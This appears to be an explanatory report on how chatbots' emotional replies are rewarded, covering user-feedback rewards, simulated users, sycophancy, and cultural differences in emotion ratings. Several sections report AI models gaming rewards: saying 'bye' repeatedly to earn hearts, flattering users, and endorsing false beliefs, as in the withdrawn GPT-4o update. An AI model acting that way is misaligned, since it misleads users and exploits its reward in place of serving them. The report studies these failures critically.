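On images of Chinese subjects, the judges' scores differed on average by 0.94 points from the Chinese raters' and by 1.83 from the American raters'. All six judges, including the American ones, leaned toward the Chinese raters. Much of this lean arose because the judges rarely gave scores of 1 or 2 and the Chinese raters were more generous on these images. Lee and colleagues deliberately included images that divided the groups, and they caution that the direction of the lean depends on the selection. The Chinese and American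 raters' scores differed by 2.16 points on the same images, so the judges were still closer to the American raters than the Chinese raters were.

A company could try to correct such a lean by naming the people whose standards the judge should apply, but this only partly worked when Lee and colleagues tested it. They told the judges to answer as an American or as a Chinese person, and the scores moved in the intended direction. On Chinese images, however, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters even when told to answer as an American. Showing the judges five images with human scores moved their own scores slightly further from the American raters', even when Americans had supplied the example scores.

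This test used images to measure visual taste, not emotional tone, and the human groups were very small. It would be easy to adapt to condolences. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately, which would require far fewer human ratings than labelling a whole dataset. The company would still have to choose which groups of mourners to ask.

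## The view that the user's own feelings should decide

When someone writes that their mother has died, a rater or clinician has to guess how a reply will feel to that person, who finds out by reading it. The user also lives with the result, so a company needs a good reason to overrule the user's reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta make a similar case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They object that expert raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and that these raters' judgments may not match the priorities of everyday users.

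### What outside readers miss

The outside readers in *CAREBench*, who had only the written stories, ticked fewer emotions than the storytellers did. Where readers saw any positive feelings, they ticked 3.4 on average, compared with 4.1 for the storytellers. For negative feelings, the averages were 3.2 and 3.4. Readers also rated negative feelings as slightly less intense and tended to overestimate how urgent the situation was.

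An F1 score measures how well two sets of labels match, with 1 for a perfect match. Readers scored 0.72 on sadness and 0.69 on anger, but only 0.33 on calm and 0.24 on sympathy. Calm is pleasant and low in arousal, so a restrained condolence may be meant to produce calm, which outsiders find hard to recognize.

In one story, a friend's mother had died at 96 after a long illness, and the narrator reported feeling "OK". When asked how the situation had helped or hurt, the narrator said it had done neither. An outside reader, answering as if they were the narrator, wrote that it had hurt because someone they knew had died. The reader may have answered based on what people ought to feel. A rater with the same expectation might well choose the effusive condolence.

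The dataset treats each person's own report as correct, so it cannot show that people know their own feelings. It also covers feelings about events, not about chat replies, and all its participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 estimated the intensity of people's negative feelings more accurately than the human readers did, with typical errors of 0.24 and 0.25 of the scale, compared with 0.32 for the readers. The readers were better than the models at naming positive feelings.

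### Rewards from users' reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply by pressing and holding it. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was associated with users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

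They then took a million conversations, marked each reply 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not, and trained a reward model to predict the mark. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so they oversampled those replies until they made up 10% of the data. This multiplies every reply's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, which raises the scores but doesn't change the ranking of replies.

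In the last stage, Meta combined the heart reward with two reward models trained on experts' labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta compared three versions of the chat model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
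|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The replies stayed the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart to close a conversation and farewells therefore earn a high reward. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says the day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart drops that question and adds that tough times are temporary. This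 reward would also tend to discourage the invitation to talk that ends the short condolence in the opening example of the bereaved user.

These data record only the feelings of users who tap hearts, at the moment they tap. Everyone else counts as a zero, whether they hated the reply, liked it without tapping, or never use hearts. Suppose 30% of bereaved users prefer the effusive reply and 0.5% of them add a heart when they receive it, while the other 70% prefer the restrained reply but only 0.1% of them add a heart. The effusive reply then gets hearts from 0.15% of users and the restrained one from 0.07%, so the reply that most users like less has about twice the predicted chance of a heart. These numbers are invented, but people who enjoy effusive messages could easily be more likely to add hearts too.

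### Rewards from a simulated user

A heart on a single reply says little about how a person feels at the end of a long conversation, and few companies would want to practise on grieving people with a half-trained model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the user with a language model playing a character. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model invents a person from a few seeds, such as personality traits and things the person might say to a friend.
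2. It writes the person's problem and a hidden wish for the conversation, and sets out which kinds of reply will raise or lower the person's mood.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, plays the person. After each reply it reasons about how the person would react, and moves a mood score between 0 and 100 by up to 10 points.
4. The final mood score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the conversation.

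With this reward, a small model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of mid-2025. Its math performance barely declined. Praise and empathy became much more common in its replies, while advice stayed rare.

The character's wishes come from a script that a language model wrote, and the reactions come from what DeepSeek-V3 learned about people from its training data, so no living person's feelings enter the reward directly. Wang and colleagues call the scores "verifiable" because each one follows from explicit reasoning about the script, but they did not check the scores against a real person's feelings in the same conversation.

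*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulator and tested it against an established measure. Across conversations with different chat models, the simulated user's final mood correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as counselling. However, DeepSeek-V3 also filled in the questionnaire, working from the character's simulated thoughts. The correlation therefore shows that the model's outputs are consistent with one another, which is a much weaker result than agreement with people would be. The trained model's score of 79.2 has the same weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in that test.

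In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character is scripted to want to hear that they were not at fault, and the reward goes up when the model agrees, regardless of who was to blame. Another 57 characters want sincere praise. Agreement doesn't always raise the reward, though, since 132 characters want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong.

The characters' temperament also affects the results of training. Wang and colleagues built a second set of characters who were harder to please and more reserved about their feelings. A model trained on them scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and one that did not write out its reasoning first scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. The mood score also combines emotion with how much the character participates in the conversation. A character who became calm and quiet could therefore score lower than one who became talkative, even though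 many mourners would welcome the calm.

Simulating users is still more reasonable than it may sound, because the strongest models in *CAREBench* estimated intensity well. Simulated users might predict the average bereaved person's reaction better than a single hired rater does. But the four open models that *CAREBench* tested on this did poorly at reproducing how readers differed from one another, even when given a description of each reader's personality and background. A simulator that predicts only typical reactions is not much help if the aim is to serve the particular user.

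### Reward models for communities and individuals

Another approach is to learn each group's preferences separately. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) did this for Reddit communities in *PrefPalette*, using votes on comments instead of raters' choices. They argue that raters tend to give respectable answers. If a user asks for something relaxing to watch, for example, a rater might pick the reply that recommends *Planet Earth* while privately preferring *Love Island*.

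The system describes comments with 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as empathy, humour and directness, and ten are values, such as tradition and security. For each attribute, a large language model rewrote comments to show more or less of it while keeping the meaning. A small model then learned to tell which version had more, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, a preference model learned how much each attribute counts in a given context. In symbols, it represents a comment as

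$$h = h_{\text{text}} + \sum_{a} \alpha_a h_a$$

where $h_{\text{text}}$ represents the post and the comment, $h_a$ is the small model's representation of attribute $a$, and the weights $\alpha_a$ add up to 1 and change with the context. During training, Li and colleagues switched off the sum more and more often, so that the finished model could work from the text alone.

Across 45 communities, the system predicted which of two comments won more net votes with an average accuracy 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. Support communities gave weight to empathy, while a forum about malicious compliance gave weight to sarcasm. A chatbot could use such differences to answer a bereaved person differently from someone swapping office stories.

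The votes, however, come from the community's readers. When someone posts about a parent's death, other members decide which condolence ranks highest, and the poster has at most one vote among many. The idea of what counts as empathy comes from the language model that rewrote the comments. PrefPalette therefore measures what a community approves of, which may be closer to a feeling rule than to the feelings of the person addressed.

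A reward model for one person must be trained on that person's own choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* reduces the number of choices needed by learning each person's mix of a few shared reward functions. Inconsistent choices are a smaller problem than they seem. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people repeated 68% of their choices three days later. If every choice had the same chance of matching a fixed preference, a 68% repeat rate would put that chance at 80%. The majority of five choices on the same question would then match the preference 94% of the time.

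Relevant data about a user's own feelings is harder to get. Most people rarely write about a death, and someone who likes jokes while fixing a spreadsheet may not want any in the week a relative dies. A new user has no history, so the company has to begin with a default manner, which can only be based on other people's feelings.

### Replies that please now and harm later

People don't always like what is good for them, and a reward built on their reactions could teach a model to flatter. Some evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues fitted a model to predict raters' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data from features of the replies. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

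*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a follow-up from November 2026, narrows this finding. It examines three preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. For example, a bereaved user who says the week has been unbearable deserves agreement, so a count of validating replies that ignored whether agreement was appropriate would exaggerate the problem.

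Even a local lean towards agreement can grow in training, because optimisation enlarges whatever tilt the reward contains. To find where the tilt comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs in which one reply endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If $P$ is the share of people who prefer the agreeing reply, the quantity that matters is the average of

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

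over such pairs. When this average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the reward favours agreement on average. Strong rejections count heavily. Nine pairs in which the agreeing reply wins 60–40 contribute 3.65 in total, and a single pair in which it loses 98–2 contributes −3.89, which is enough to tip the average the other way.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief or challenge. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, and the agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. This kind of selection would thus amplify better labels just as reliably as worse ones.

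They also suspect that the problem is worse when people judge replies to their own messages, because someone with a mistaken belief may reward a reply for sharing it. They have not tested this, but it matters for the view that users should decide, since users always judge replies to their own messages. An independent rater may not share the user's mistake.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues regard as consistent with their theory. It later added that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because several things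 changed at once, the episode is not a clean test of user feedback, but it does show that a real product can go wrong in the way critics of this view expect.

A simulated user might not have detected the problem with the withdrawn update. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a GPT-4o version from August 2024 had an average mood score of 31.8. A version from March 2025, the month before that update, scored 79.9 and ranked first on the leaderboard. The newer version may have become much better at comforting people, more flattering, or both. The mood score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it rises whenever the simulated user gets what it was scripted to want.

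### Warmth and factual errors

Training a model to please people can make it less reliable as well as more flattering. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a warmer style alone affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations, rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the rewritten pairs. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

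Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, 11 points when it stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when it expressed both an emotion and a false belief. A bereaved person who wrongly thinks that one missed tablet caused the death would be an example of the last case.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on new replies was not itself the cause. Warm replies were shorter, but length explained little of the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

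These five models all date from 2024, and they learned warmth by imitating rewritten replies, without any reward from users. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that hearts or thumbs-up ratings cause factual errors, or that a newer model must become less accurate to become warmer. It still makes the concern about Meta's method more serious, because that method made replies warmer and its heart reward was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The heart reward also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since few users add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

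### Delayed ratings and considered judgments

Defenders of the view can answer that a heart reaction is a poor measure of what users feel, and that companies should ask them later. A user who enjoyed the effusive condolence at midnight might find it hollow a week later, or might still be grateful for it. Han and colleagues suggest exploring signals such as trust and continued use, but warn that long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

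Delayed ratings are more practical for comparing whole models than for training a reward model, because the events of a week could easily obscure the effect of one condolence. For a comparison, suppose the choice between two versions explains 0.01% of the variation in how people rate their conversations a week later. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need about 39,000 answers per version. If one in twenty users responds, that requires nearly 800,000 users per version, which large companies have.

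Continued use would be a risky substitute for asking users how they feel, because people who become unhealthily attached to a chatbot come back often, and a mourner who got what they needed may not come back at all.

Companies can also ask users for a considered judgment about how they want the model to treat them. A user could say in advance, "Comfort me, but tell me if I'm wrong", and the model could do so even when flattery would earn a heart. Such wishes seem to last, since those of the *PRISM-X* participants mostly stayed the same over two years. But Li and colleagues' point about respectable answers applies here, because people may ask for honesty because it sounds mature and then resent it. If a company sets aside their stated wish for that reason, it is again deciding for them what they really want.

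### Limits on what personalisation may change

A more modest version of the view lets users decide the manner of a reply and leaves its facts and safety alone. The bereaved user could choose between long and short, or between intense and calm, but could not choose to have a dangerous belief confirmed. In symbols, training would look for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_{\text{user}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[q(x,y)\big] \ge q_{\min}$$

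where $r_{\text{user}}$ is the user's reward, $q$ scores accuracy and safety, and $q_{\min}$ is a minimum that user approval cannot buy off. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule for hearts, under which the heart reward would count only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to permit a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation and discourage it elsewhere.

Shapira and colleagues work out a limit aimed at sycophancy. Whenever a user holds a false belief, training subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply that endorses it. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model is

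$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, as before. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5 and the advantage disappears. Any sycophancy already in the starting model remains.

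The rule also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which a reply can express through tone or emphasis, and a way to establish that the belief is false. Checking the belief is feasible when it concerns a missed tablet, but much less clearly so when a user writes, "I was a bad daughter". A comforting reply to that might be kind, untrue or both, and nobody can look up which in a reference book.

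Separating manner from content may be difficult in practice too. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewrites were meant to change only the style, yet the models trained on them made more factual errors. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. A company that lets users choose a warmer manner would have to test how the model answers people who are both sad and mistaken.

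## How much emotional judgments differ between cultures

Hiring raters in only one or two countries does little harm if people elsewhere would judge the replies similarly. The word lists discussed earlier support this assumption better for valence than for arousal. But comparing two replies involves more than scoring words, because the choice also depends on which feelings the rater thinks a reply should encourage. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai of Stanford University has the best-developed account of how such preferences vary between cultures.

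### Affect valuation theory

Tsai's affect valuation theory distinguishes actual affect, how people feel, from ideal affect, how they want to feel. Tsai proposes that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament does the reverse, and that people's ideal affect influences what they do and whom they like.

Tsai measures both with a questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they feel various states over a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to feel them. Ratings of "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" give a score for high-arousal positive feelings, here called excitement. Ratings of "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" give a score for low-arousal positive feelings, here called calm.

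In the second study of *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006), European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did. Chinese Americans valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either of the other groups. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement and calm they actually felt.

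Tsai's explanation is that American culture encourages people to influence their surroundings, which takes energy, while East Asian cultures encourage them to adjust to others, which takes calm attention. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) report that goals of influence and adjustment accounted for the group differences in ideal affect. Dave (2026) summarises research that found a similar contrast in popular media, including children's storybooks, with more open-mouthed, toothy smiles and fewer closed-mouth, calm ones in American than in Chinese media.

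*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later combined the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets. Cultural differences in ideal affect were again larger than those in actual affect, and European Americans valued excitement more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did. These results held across research teams and in unpublished data, so they don't depend only on Tsai's laboratory or on journals' preference for positive findings.

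People in some cultures use the middle of a rating scale more than others, so the meta-analysis standardised each person's answers before comparing groups. A rating $x$ became

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of that person's ratings across all the feelings. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it makes every score relative. Two people may want excitement equally, but if one of them minds dullness less and rates it higher, that person's average rises and their excitement score falls. An earlier study found that Taiwanese participants valued dull, sluggish states more than European Americans did. Some of the gap in excitement could therefore reflect a greater tolerance of unpleasant feelings.

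The prediction about calm has less support. Some later studies found no difference between European Americans and East Asians, and a few found that European Americans valued calm more. The meta-analysis found that European Americans came to value calm more between 2002 and 2023, which offers a partial explanation. Tsai and colleagues mention financial crises, political polarisation and social media as possible causes of this change, but did not test them. If ideals can change this much in twenty years, a preference dataset may become out of date even for the population that supplied it.

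A small study in Japan and Brazil gave mixed results. De Almeida and Uchida (2021), in *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, gave the questionnaire to 54 students in each country and obtained these averages:

| | Ideal excitement | Actual excitement | Ideal calm | Actual calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The excitement scores fit the theory well, since the two groups felt equally excited but wanted different amounts of excitement. The calm scores show the opposite pattern, since the groups wanted almost the same amount of calm but differed greatly in how calm they felt. De Almeida and Uchida had also expected Brazilians to prefer excitement to calm, as earlier research on Latin Americans suggested, but found no significant difference. The samples were small, and the Japanese students were paid and answered in a laboratory,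 while the Brazilians were unpaid and answered elsewhere.

### What the theory predicts about replies

According to the theory, people should like a reply that expresses or encourages the feelings they value. Someone who values excitement should enjoy congratulations in capital letters with exclamation marks, while someone who values calm should prefer a quieter message. Tsai and colleagues cite studies that link ideal affect to which products, physicians and friends people choose and whom they hire.

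The Japanese and Brazilian figures give a rough idea of how large the effect on labels might be. Individual scores for ideal excitement had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the half-point gap between the countries is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. But if the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen Japanese student would value excitement more than a randomly chosen Brazilian student about 28% of the time.

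Suppose raters chose between an excited and a calm reply based only on how much they valued excitement. If 30% of the Japanese students chose the excited reply, about 62% of the Brazilian students would too. That gap is narrower than the one between the two groups in the invented example of the grieving user. The gap in real choices would probably be smaller still, because raters also respond to length, accuracy and much else.

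Answering the questionnaire also differs from rating a condolence. Its questions are about a typical week, and the meta-analysis deliberately excluded studies of what people want to feel at a particular moment. Someone who loves excitement may not want any after a funeral. Raters are also choosing for someone else, and may set aside their own ideal when they imagine a bereaved stranger.

### Ratings of the same pictures

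Researchers can compare judgments more directly by showing people in two countries the same pictures. *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared 120 Chinese students' ratings of 816 photographs from a standard collection with 2001 ratings from 100 American students. The table gives the number of photographs whose ratings differed significantly between the two groups.

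| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 259 (32%) | 101 (12%) |
| Men | 165 (20%) | 130 (16%) |

The table counts differences in the level of the scores, which the correlations between word lists ignored. This is why its figures seem to contradict the word lists, on which people in different countries agreed better about valence. Most of the valence differences went in the same direction. Chinese women gave the lower score on 194 of the 259 photographs, and Chinese men on 130 of the 165. Despite this shift, *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System (IAPS) around the World* reports strong correlations between Chinese and American ratings of the collection.

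The count also leaves out many smaller differences. Because Huang and colleagues tested 816 pictures, they set a very strict threshold for significance. With groups of this size, the two averages had to differ by roughly 0.8 standard deviations to count as significant. Raters within a country also tend to agree less about arousal, which makes real differences in arousal harder to detect.

American and Chinese women differed on whether erotic pictures were pleasant or unpleasant. American women gave negative average scores to 31 of 100 erotic pictures, and Chinese women to 67. Men in the two countries hardly differed. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in the other eight categories, which included violence, landscapes and sport. They excluded smokers, drinkers and people with a psychiatric history from the Chinese sample, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated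 the cultural differences.

Kawai, Lukács and Ansorge (2021), in *A new type of pictorial database*, ran a larger study using 583 black-and-white silhouettes, which have fewer local details than photographs. They collected ratings from 777 people in the United States and 869 in mainland China. Each person rated either valence or arousal. The two countries' average valence scores correlated at 0.94, but their average arousal scores correlated at only 0.28. Noise cannot explain the low arousal correlation, because the arousal averages had a reliability of 0.92 in both countries.

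Americans tended to rate both pleasant and unpleasant images as more arousing than neutral ones. In China, arousal ratings rose with pleasantness, so unpleasant images scored low. Kawai and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may place more value on controlling emotion and avoiding conflict. Alternatively, some may have taken high arousal to mean something like "lively" or "uplifting" and given frightening images low scores without finding them calm.

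Agreement about arousal varied considerably with age. Scores from Chinese raters aged 18 to 27 correlated with the American scores at 0.53, but the correlations for the next three age groups were 0.22, 0.17 and −0.07. Younger people may share more media with Americans, as Kawai and colleagues speculate, or they may be more familiar with the psychological meaning of arousal. Recruitment also differed. A market research company supplied the Chinese participants, and Kawai and colleagues excluded 35% of them for poor data, compared with 4% of the Americans. Chinese and American raters do disagree about arousal, but the correlation of 0.28 may exaggerate how differently people in the two countries feel.

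### Emotion in public posts

People's messages to one another also reveal something about how their culture expresses emotion. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* compared 2,191 American Twitter users with the same number of users of the Chinese platform Weibo, matched by age and gender. On both platforms, posts with valence further from neutral also used more arousing words. The table shows how much arousal rose for each unit of valence away from neutral.

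| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Positive posts | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Americans therefore used more arousing language as their posts became more pleasant or more unpleasant, which fits Tsai's theory. Weibo users wrote excitedly about celebrities and public events, while Twitter users more often celebrated personal events.

However, the comparison relies on the translated English word scores described earlier, and the silhouette study gives more reason to doubt those scores for arousal, which is where the platforms differed. Weibo posts were also longer, averaging 57 words compared with 16 on Twitter. A longer post mixes more kinds of words, which could weaken the relationship between its average valence and its average arousal. Even with perfect measurements, the study would show how people write in public, and they may want something different from a chatbot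 in private.

### Which emotions a society approves of

People can agree that an emotion is pleasant but disagree about whether it is proper to show it. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) studied both judgments in *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions in Hong Kong and the Netherlands*. They asked 244 students in Hong Kong and 253 in the Netherlands six questions about each emotion, three about the student's own view and three about how the student's society saw it. Both groups rated schadenfreude as unpleasant, so the researchers dropped it and compared the remaining 22.

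| Question about the emotion | Emotions on which the groups differed |
|---|---|
| How positive is it? | 10 of 22 |
| How aroused is it? | 5 of 22 |
| Does it bring people together? | 6 of 22 |
| Does society see it as appropriate? | 8 of 22 |
| Does society value it? | 12 of 22 |
| Does society approve of it? | 13 of 22 |

The groups generally differed more about what their societies valued and approved of than about the emotions themselves. This matters for preference labels because raters may follow local feeling rules instead of their own taste. But the answers are students' beliefs about their societies, and students may misjudge what other people think.

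Some differences contradict a simple contrast between a West that values excitement and an East that values calm. In Hong Kong, a rise of one standard deviation in an emotion's perceived arousal went with a rise of 0.25 in how much students thought their society valued it. In the Netherlands, the figure was 0.05. Dutch students also thought their society valued peacefulness more than Hong Kong students thought theirs did. Sun and colleagues had predicted a stronger link between arousal and perceived social value in the Netherlands. They suggest that younger people in Hong Kong may judge emotions by new criteria, or that the study's questions measured something different from ideal affect.

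The second explanation is plausible because Tsai asks people what they want to feel themselves, so the study is not a direct failed replication of affect valuation theory. But it does give companies reason to be cautious about setting a chatbot's tone by region. Hong Kong students rated tenderness and being moved as more positive, and as more appropriate in their society, than Dutch students did. Dutch students rated compassion as more positive and thought that their society valued it more. An engineer could not predict this pattern from the supposed East Asian preference for calm alone, and all three emotions matter in a message of condolence.

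### Recognising emotions across groups

People who disagree about which emotions are proper may still recognise them in one another. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 97 studies in which people judged emotions expressed by members of their own and other groups. People recognised emotions across groups better than chance, but were about 9 percentage points more accurate within their own group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

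Recognition across cultures also depends on the emotion. Huang and colleagues describe research on vocal sounds with English listeners and the Himba of Namibia. Both groups reliably identified anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise in each other's voices. They did not both do so for triumph, relief and sensual pleasure. The positive feelings that chat replies try to express may therefore be harder to recognise across cultures than the obvious negative ones.

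Text lacks facial expressions and tone of voice, so a reader has to rely on context and knowledge of the idiom. A widely discussed emotion dataset shows what can happen when raters lack one or both.

### The GoEmotions dataset

In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), 82 raters labeled 58,009 English Reddit comments, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". All the raters were native English speakers from India. They had to identify the emotions that the writer expressed, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't reasonably sure of any. They saw each comment without the name of the forum or the comment it answered.

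Three raters judged each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Grief had some of the lowest agreement and was also rare. Admiration was about 30 times as frequent. A model trained on the labels scored 0 out of 1 on grief. With so few examples of grief, the dataset would have been a poor guide to the messages of bereaved users even if every label had been right.

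In a footnote about their choice of raters, Demszky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Indian and American English speakers' emotion judgments largely share the same dimensions. But that research concerned tone of voice, and, as in Osgood's studies, shared dimensions don't guarantee shared judgments. Demszky and colleagues list the raters' origin among the biases that probably affect the labels and any model trained on them. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, repeats this warning but wrongly implies that only three people did the labelling.

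The best-known criticism comes from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. It took 1,000 random comments, asked its own raters whether the original emotion label was reasonably accurate, and counted 308 serious errors, or about 30%. The same article promotes the company's service, so the company had a commercial interest in finding many errors. Random sampling makes the 30% figure uncertain by only about 3 percentage points, and there is more uncertainty about what the figure measures.

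Surge AI has published examples of several kinds of mistake in GoEmotions. The dataset labels "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, which is hard to defend in any variety of English. The label for "hell yeah my brother" is annoyance, probably because a rater took the mild swearing as hostile. "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." has the label love, which misses the sarcasm. Other comments are hard for anyone to interpret without context, such as a remark about someone's "traps", which makes sense only to a reader who knows it comes from a bodybuilding forum and refers to the trapezius muscles.

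Only some of these mistakes have much to do with culture. Surge AI used American raters who knew Reddit well, tested them on slang and sarcasm, and argued that raters should see the context. Its raters also judged existing labels, while the original raters had to choose from a long list. Because of all these differences, nobody can say how many of the 308 errors came from the original raters' nationality. Surge AI also doesn't report how many of its own labels a second group of Americans would have rejected, so some of the errors may be ordinary disagreement.

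Whether a label is an error also depends on what it should record. The instructions asked for the writer's emotion, so a label is correct if it matches what the writer felt. American Reddit users probably have more in common with most of the writers than the Indian raters did, and their reading of slang deserves more trust. But they are still guessing, and the outside readers in *CAREBench* often guessed wrong about people who shared their language.

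If the label should instead record how a reader feels, the American reading is no more correct than the Indian one, because an Indian reader who finds a swear word hostile is not mistaken about their own reaction. A chatbot that learned from the American labels might greet that reader with "hell yeah", while one that learned from the Indian labels might classify an American user's friendly swearing as offensive. A company with users in both countries needs to know how each group reads a phrase and which group a user belongs to. Changing one set of labels to match the other would discard one group's readings.

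In a fairer test, Indian and American raters would label the same comments under the same instructions, once with the context and once without. The writers could report what they meant. Researchers could then distinguish the effects of missing context, unfamiliar slang, and real differences in how people react.

### The CEDAR benchmark

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced CEDAR, a newer dataset with labels collected separately in each language. It tests whether models can predict emotional responses that differ between cultures. It covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, with 14 possible emotions. Each language has 1,166 text items and 400 that add an image. One example shows white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or even festive elsewhere.

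Dai and colleagues built the text part of the dataset as follows:

1. A language model wrote about 42,000 short scenes, each with a question about how a person in it would feel.
2. Three models predicted the emotion in each language. Scenes stayed in the set only if the predictions differed between languages, which left about 7,000.
3. From each group of similar scenes, the researchers kept the one whose predicted emotions differed most in valence and arousal.
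4. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every remaining scene, and the majority label became the answer.

Native speakers supplied the final labels, but models had already chosen scenes on which cultures seemed likely to disagree. CEDAR can therefore show what disagreements look like, but not how often they occur. The share of scenes that passed the second step, about one in six, doesn't measure that frequency either, because it reflects models' guesses about people. The table gives the number of text scenes that received each label in three of the languages.

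| | English | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 91 | 212 | 129 |
| Contentment | 264 | 153 | 163 |
| Embarrassment | 166 | 143 | 326 |

English speakers chose one of the two pleasant labels, happiness or contentment, for 355 scenes, and Swahili speakers did so for 365. But the Swahili speakers mostly chose happiness, while the English speakers mostly chose contentment. Dai and colleagues class happiness as high in arousal and contentment as low. The word and silhouette ratings also agree more across cultures on valence than on arousal. Translation may explain part of the difference in labels, since the Swahili word for happiness may cover some of what English speakers call contentment.

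The Japanese figure for embarrassment is well above the average of 207 across all seven languages. Dai and colleagues attribute such differences to cultural norms, which is plausible for scenes about social situations. But because of how they chose the scenes, the figure isn't evidence that Japanese people feel embarrassed more often in daily life.

Majority labels also overstate how much speakers of the same language agree. About 79% of the text labels had a valid minority answer, where some native speakers of the same language reasonably chose another emotion. A model that learned a single Japanese reaction to a scene would still be wrong for some Japanese users.

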